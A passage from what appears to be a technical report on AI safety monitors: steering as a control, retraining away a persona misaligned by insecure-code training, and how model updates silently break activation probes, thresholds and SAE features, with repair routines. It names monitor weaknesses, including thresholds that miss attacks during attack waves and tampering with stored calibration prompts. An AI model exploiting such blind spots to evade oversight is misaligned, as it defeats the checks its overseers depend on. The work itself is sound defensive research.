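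To turn such graphs into a filter, a developer would need a rule that applies to all of them, such as a ban on one kind of feature feeding another. They would then have to measure how often the rule flags harmless prompts and misses harmful ones. Barez and colleagues have proposed a circuit monitor and given a worked example, but its error rates are unknown. There is very little public evidence of circuits operating as controls in a live system. For now, a circuit is more likely to help developers decide where to place an ordinary probe, or which cue to remove from a model before release.

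### Always on, on a flag, or before release

There is also little evidence about steering in products. The experiments above used benchmarks and research prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steered in an audit before its release. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that developers would need to evaluate steered models carefully before deploying them. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the loss of ability explained before anyone relied on the technique.

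Always-on steering is the hardest to justify because its side effects reach every user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a prompt classifier is uncertain. The steering could then be quite strong, since most conversations would not receive it.

To estimate roughly what this would achieve, suppose a probe has the error rates from the earlier example, so it flags 90 of 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. The next table applies the rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured on Phi-3 Mini to the flagged conversations.

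| Response to a flag | Harmful conversations refused, of 90 | Harmless conversations refused, of 10,000 | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 600 | 68.8% |
| Add a safety prompt | 63 | 1,800 | 68.0% |
| Hold the refusal feature at 10 | 82 | 4,100 | 58.6% |
| Block | 90 | 10,000 | no answers |

Steering is a compromise between adding a safety prompt and blocking the conversation. With steering, the model still answers more than half of the users whom the probe flagged by mistake, though less accurately. The prompts that a real probe flags by mistake would probably look more suspicious than the safe prompts in the test, so the model might refuse more of them. None of these measures helps with the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed.

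A steering method with a built-in trigger can still have side effects. The learned vector in Yang and colleagues' comparison adjusts its strength for each token, but its answers still lost much of their relevance to the instruction. However, every answer in those tests was supposed to include the concept, so they didn't measure whether the method can leave an answer alone when no change is needed, which a deployed control would have to do.

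Developers can use the finding to correct a model before release, which avoids intervening in a live model. Wang and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%. A similar amount of training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5%. After longer training, some other kinds of bad behaviour had still not fully returned to their original levels.

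The persona feature is still useful as a warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, when the misalignment test still gave a score of zero. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who saw the feature's activity rise could inspect the data and replace the bad examples. They wouldn't need to decide how strongly to steer the model, and a false alarm would mean some extra checking but wouldn't spoil any customer's answer.

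Retraining on good answers doesn't penalise the feature's activity, so the developer can still use the feature to check the result. But Wang and colleagues warn that a short round of retraining won't repair every kind of misalignment. They had created the misalignment they repaired, and knew which examples had caused it.

Steering is faster than retraining. If a harmful persona appears in a model already in use, an operator can subtract the persona's direction without waiting for new training data, adjust the strength as test results come in, and switch the intervention off if it does more harm than good. Steering could therefore be a reasonable stopgap while the developer retrains the model, provided that someone first tests the steered version on ordinary work in every language its customers use.

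## Keeping monitors working when the model is updated

Retraining a model to correct a fault also changes the activations that its monitors read. So do routine changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. A probe keeps producing scores after such a change and gives no sign that the activations are different, so an operator can't know whether the scores still mean the same thing without retesting the probe.

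### Why a probe belongs to one set of weights

A probe's weights determine how much each entry of an activation counts towards the score. The meaning of each entry depends on how the model's training happened to turn out, so a probe from one model usually doesn't work on an unrelated one. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, swapped probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two models' activations have the same length, so the probes ran without adjustment, but did no better than guessing.

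An updated model starts from the old weights and keeps much of their structure. Suppose harmless prompts have activations near (0, 0) and harmful ones near (4, 0), and a probe with weights (1, 0) flags any score of 2 or more. If an update rotates the harmful direction by 30 degrees, the harmful prompts move to about (3.5, 2) and score about 3.5 instead of 4, so the probe still works. If the update rotates it by 90 degrees, they move to (0, 4) and score 0, so the probe misses all of them. The activations still contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart, and a new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them as well as the old probe did before the update.

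Real updates can turn a direction considerably without doing much harm to a probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. Tsatsos then tested each probe, unchanged, on two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and it also held up on a second collection of prompts. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC, so an operator can't judge a probe by measuring how far the direction has turned.

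### Which updates damage probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared several common kinds of update. Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which the developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA trains such weights on top of a quantised model.

Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, froze them, and ran them on up to twelve updated versions of each model. Five updates were forms of quantisation, and seven were fine-tunes on general instructions, on refusals or on removing personal data from text. Duan trained probes for four monitoring tasks at six layers, with five training runs for each. That gives 2,880 combinations, or cells, of which 2,520 were available because three of the quantised versions didn't exist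 for Gemma. Before the full experiment, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, and a failure as an AUROC below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cells with a big drop | Cells that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits while loading the model | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of the weights in advance | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
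| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to preserve most of the information a probe uses as well. Fine-tuning damaged probes almost equally whether or not the developer merged the added weights into the model, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than from how the system runs them.

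Some monitors suffered far more than others.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Cells with a big drop | Cells that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse, as opposed to harmless ones that resemble them | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

The experiment's design partly explains why the personal-data probes did worst. Two of the seven fine-tunes changed how the model handles personal data, and the personal-data probes started closest to the failure threshold. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning data was about refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always make its monitor unreliable.

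The percentages look more precise than they are, because the 2,520 cells come from only two models and the merged fine-tunes nearly duplicate the separate ones. Tsatsos also found almost no loss after much heavier training. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, as an operator would, while Duan counted all six layers equally. The two studies also used different models, tasks and training data, and nobody has worked out how much each difference matters. Duan's study shows that fine-tuning can break a probe, but it doesn't establish that this will happen 43% of the time.

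The information that probes rely on nearly always survived the update. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Monitors that read a model's replies may need more attention than those that read prompts. In a small comparison, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on replies and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would damage, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and how widely the probe separates its two classes. When an operator has time to recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them with these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing them with simple averages from past updates. The predictions helped much less when the method's training data did not include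 the model being updated. An operator can therefore use them to decide which probes to test first, but not which to skip.

### A threshold can fail while the ranking survives

AUROC measures only whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If a model update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags every harmless prompt that used to score above 1.03, which is about 15% of them. The table adds harmful prompts, whose scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation.

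| What the update does to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Adds 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Subtracts 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |
| Multiplies it by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes of this size in real models. They tested 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran it on the new version without changing the probe or its threshold. They repeated the test on two of the updates with a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

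The largest change came when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. None of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria, but on a service with a million harmless conversations a day, the Mistral increase would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000.

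The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of those 10 were among the nine comparisons that started from a base model and ended with a chat model or a newer base model. In these nine, Shire and Kim gave both versions the plain prompt, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, which may have added to the shift. The other nine comparisons mostly replaced one chat model with a newer release or with the next stage of its training, which is closer to what an operator would face. The rate at least doubled in only two of these, and in both, the formatting changed along with the weights. The last four training stages, which started from models that could already chat, changed the rate by about a quarter at most.

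An update to Mistral's chat model had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. False alarms nearly disappeared, and an operator might welcome the drop and never look for the missed attacks.

Most of the change in the harmless prompts' scores was a shift and a stretch, like those in the table of invented scores. When Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the new mean and spread, the resulting false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 cases. Adjusting only the mean got that close in 73% of cases. This method can't forecast the changes because it needs the scores from after the update. Comparing the two models' activations in general doesn't help much with forecasting either. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, a common similarity measure never fell below 0.99,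 where 1 is the maximum, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

Safety training moved the thresholds particularly far. After 25 steps of LoRA training on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. A developer who briefly retrains a model to fix a safety problem should therefore expect to adjust its safety monitors too.

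An operator can easily check for this kind of failure by running the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the new model and counting how many the probe flags. Across all the layers in the first nine comparisons, this count detected 93.6% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases. It makes some mistakes because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them, so the measured rate could easily fall between 0.4% and 1.6% by chance alone. With 5,000 prompts, that range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

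### Realigning activations and resetting thresholds

A probe that no longer ranks prompts well needs a different repair from one whose threshold is in the wrong place. Duan's method, called realignment, is meant for lost ranking. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ back into something close to the old one. The old probe then reads the result:

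score = w · (A x′) + b

In the example with the 90-degree turn, A would map (0, 4) back to (4, 0), and the probe would again give a score of 4. The prompts don't need labels, because A only has to match the two models' activations. But the operator needs the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. The probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The threshold for a repair was lenient, at half of the lost AUROC, but probes typically regained much more. The personal-data probes, for example, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Fitting the matrix to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

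But realignment often fails to restore the false-positive rate. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim tried two methods on their 18 comparisons and nine fine-tunes of their own. With a ridge regression, which can rotate and stretch the activations freely, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a matrix that could only rotate them, it missed by that much in 13. The probes in these tests had kept their ranking of inputs after the update, so realignment had little to repair.

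Resetting the threshold worked much better. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this test, resetting brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset takes one pass over 1,000 prompts and no new labels.

Resetting the threshold doesn't improve the probe's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the Mistral update, the probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts at the old threshold, but only because it was flagging so many prompts of every kind. At the new threshold it caught 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. In most of the other comparisons, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

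The harmless prompts should come from the same kind of traffic that originally set the threshold. Using live traffic instead, and setting the new threshold to flag the same share of all prompts as before, works only while the share of attacks stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised the share of attacks from 1% before the update to 5% afterwards, the new threshold rose too, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. A monitor reset this way is therefore weakest during a wave of attacks. Stored prompts also need protection, because someone who can alter either the prompts or the update can deliberately make a monitor miss attacks.

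### Probes that work on more than one model

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on a particular set of weights. They keep a fixed collection of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors, and measure the angle between an input's activations u and those of each anchor, v:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

The probe takes this list of angles as input instead of the activations. If an update rotates all activations together, the angles don't change. For example, an input at (4, 0) and an anchor at (2, 2) are 45 degrees apart. Rotating both by 90 degrees moves them to (0, 4) and (−2, 2), which are still 45 degrees apart. The team joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, so nobody has to match one model's layers to another's.

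These probes were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on the model they came from, and they held up better when the team quantised or fine-tuned two Qwen models. They can also transfer to an unrelated model. On one dataset of unsafe replies, one had an AUROC of 0.864 on models it was not trained on, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on those models. On another dataset, the figures were 0.836 and 0.875.

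The method can also fail badly. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. On three newer models, AUROC for unsafe replies ranged from 0.575 to 0.876, and some of these estimates rest on very few unsafe replies. The losses were also larger when the team fixed the false-positive rate at 10%. Anchors might give an operator a usable monitor on the day a new model arrives, before anyone has collected labelled examples for it. The operator would still have to test the monitor, because they couldn't tell from the probe's scores that the transfer had failed.

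### Dictionaries after an update

An SAE takes much more compute to train than a probe, so reusing one saves more. Several studies have found that an SAE trained on a base model also works fairly well on the chat model made from it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, replaced the activations of Mistral's chat model with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. The chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The transfer failed on an early Gemma model, whose weights had changed unusually far during chat training. It also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, but these were fewer than 1% of tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports that transfer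 depends on the model and the fine-tuning.

When an old dictionary works poorly on the updated model, a little more training often helps. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral dictionary with 5 million tokens from the chat model, and it was about as good as a new one trained on 800 million. Smith and colleagues also recommend taking a dictionary trained on general text and training it further on some chat data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a simple learned map to transfer a dictionary's weights between models of different sizes, which could reduce the compute needed to train a large model's dictionary.

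A dictionary can reconstruct an updated model's activations well even when its features no longer stand for the same things. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues applied dictionaries from six base models to the corresponding chat models. The unexplained share of variance rose by only 7% to 8%, mostly because of the switch from general text to chat text. But on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

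Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and the 64 that did so in the chat version. Only five features were on both lists, which is the most worrying result for a safety control. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, since the team had to measure activations at different tokens in the two models. Even so, an operator who chose alarm features on the base model would probably be watching the wrong ones in the chat model. The labels need checking too, because they are based on texts that activated the features in the old model.

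Features that matter for steering can also be reconstructed less accurately. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well dictionaries reconstruct the direction that makes Gemma refuse. The reconstruction from a base dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction (an angle of about 31 degrees). Further training on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98 (about 11 degrees).

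These problems are manageable in research. Wang and colleagues applied a dictionary trained on the GPT-4o base model to later versions, and used steering to check what the toxic persona feature did in them. An unattended alarm gets no such check unless the operator arranges one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which could help with this check. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two versions of a model at once, so a researcher can see which concepts changed between them.

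Monitors may also need to keep working after a model is compressed. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compressed GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by setting half of their main weights to zero (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the compressed ones, though slightly less well than newly trained ones.

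Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can do more damage. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) quantised Gemma 2 2B and compared each feature's activity on the same text before and after. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
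|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

After rounding to 7 bits, the model got better at predicting text, but nearly a fifth of its features changed noticeably. A developer who checked only the model's performance would have seen no reason to recheck the dictionary. Most of the changed features became less exact rather than useless. Even at 6 bits, every feature still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with its old activity. In the quarter of features with the highest peak activity, 92% survived rounding to 6 bits, compared with 5% in the quarter with the lowest.

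These numbers seem to conflict with Duan's finding that quantisation barely harms probes, even at 4 bits. But the dictionary study simulated the simplest kind of rounding, while the probe study used methods designed to limit the damage. The studies also used different measures, and a feature's activity can change on many tokens while the feature still separates harmful from harmless prompts. It is still an open question whether features that have become less exact make worse alarms.

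### What text classifiers need

Updating the monitored model doesn't affect a separate text classifier that reads only users' prompts. Each prompt gets the same score as before, so the ranking and threshold stay the same unless users change what they write. If the classifier reads replies, its operator should measure the false-positive rate again, because the new model may write differently, but doesn't have to realign anything or retrain the classifier on new activations.

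Text classifiers are also updated. Successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, changed the list of harms it distinguishes. Shire and Kim left these releases out of their main comparison because a change in scores could simply reflect the new list. They also cite Berlin (2026) on security detectors, whose scores change with retraining, so each new release has to be recalibrated on harmless examples. The operator of a text classifier therefore has to reset thresholds too, but can usually choose when to update it and test the new version first. With a probe or self-assessment, the schedule depends on whoever updates the model.

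### A maintenance routine

The studies support most of the following steps, but the evidence in the table comes from laboratory tests on open models, not from monitors in live systems. "Update" here includes a change of prompt format or numerical precision, even without retraining.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before an update, save the harmless prompts that set the threshold, labelled harmful prompts, and the old model or its activations | No direct test, but the later steps need them |
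| Test the most vulnerable probes first, especially after fine-tuning | Good for two models; weak for predicting results on a new one |
| Count how many stored harmless prompts the old threshold flags on the new model | Good: detected 93.6% of large changes |
| Measure AUROC and the share of harmful prompts caught on the labelled examples | Good reason to do it: one update halved detection |
| If the ranking has worsened, realign the activations or retrain the probe | Good for ranking: 111 of 111 repairs succeeded, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss |
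| Reset the threshold on harmless prompts from the original kind of traffic | Good for the false-positive rate, but it doesn't restore detection |
| For dictionary features, compare the activating texts in both versions and correct the labels | Good evidence of the problem, but no test of this remedy |
| Run the repaired monitor without acting on its flags, and have people review a sample of flagged and unflagged cases | No test in these studies |

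The operator has to reset the threshold after any realignment or retraining, because both change the probe's scores. The operator should then measure detection again on harmful prompts that weren't used in the repair. If the probe catches too few of them at an acceptable false-positive rate, resetting the threshold again can't help, and the developer needs to train a new probe, probably with new examples.

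Until the repaired monitor passes these tests, the operator can delay the update or use a text classifier instead of the monitor. The classifier needs more computation per request, but a few days of that may be better than 150,000 false alarms a day or a monitor that misses half of the attacks it used to catch.
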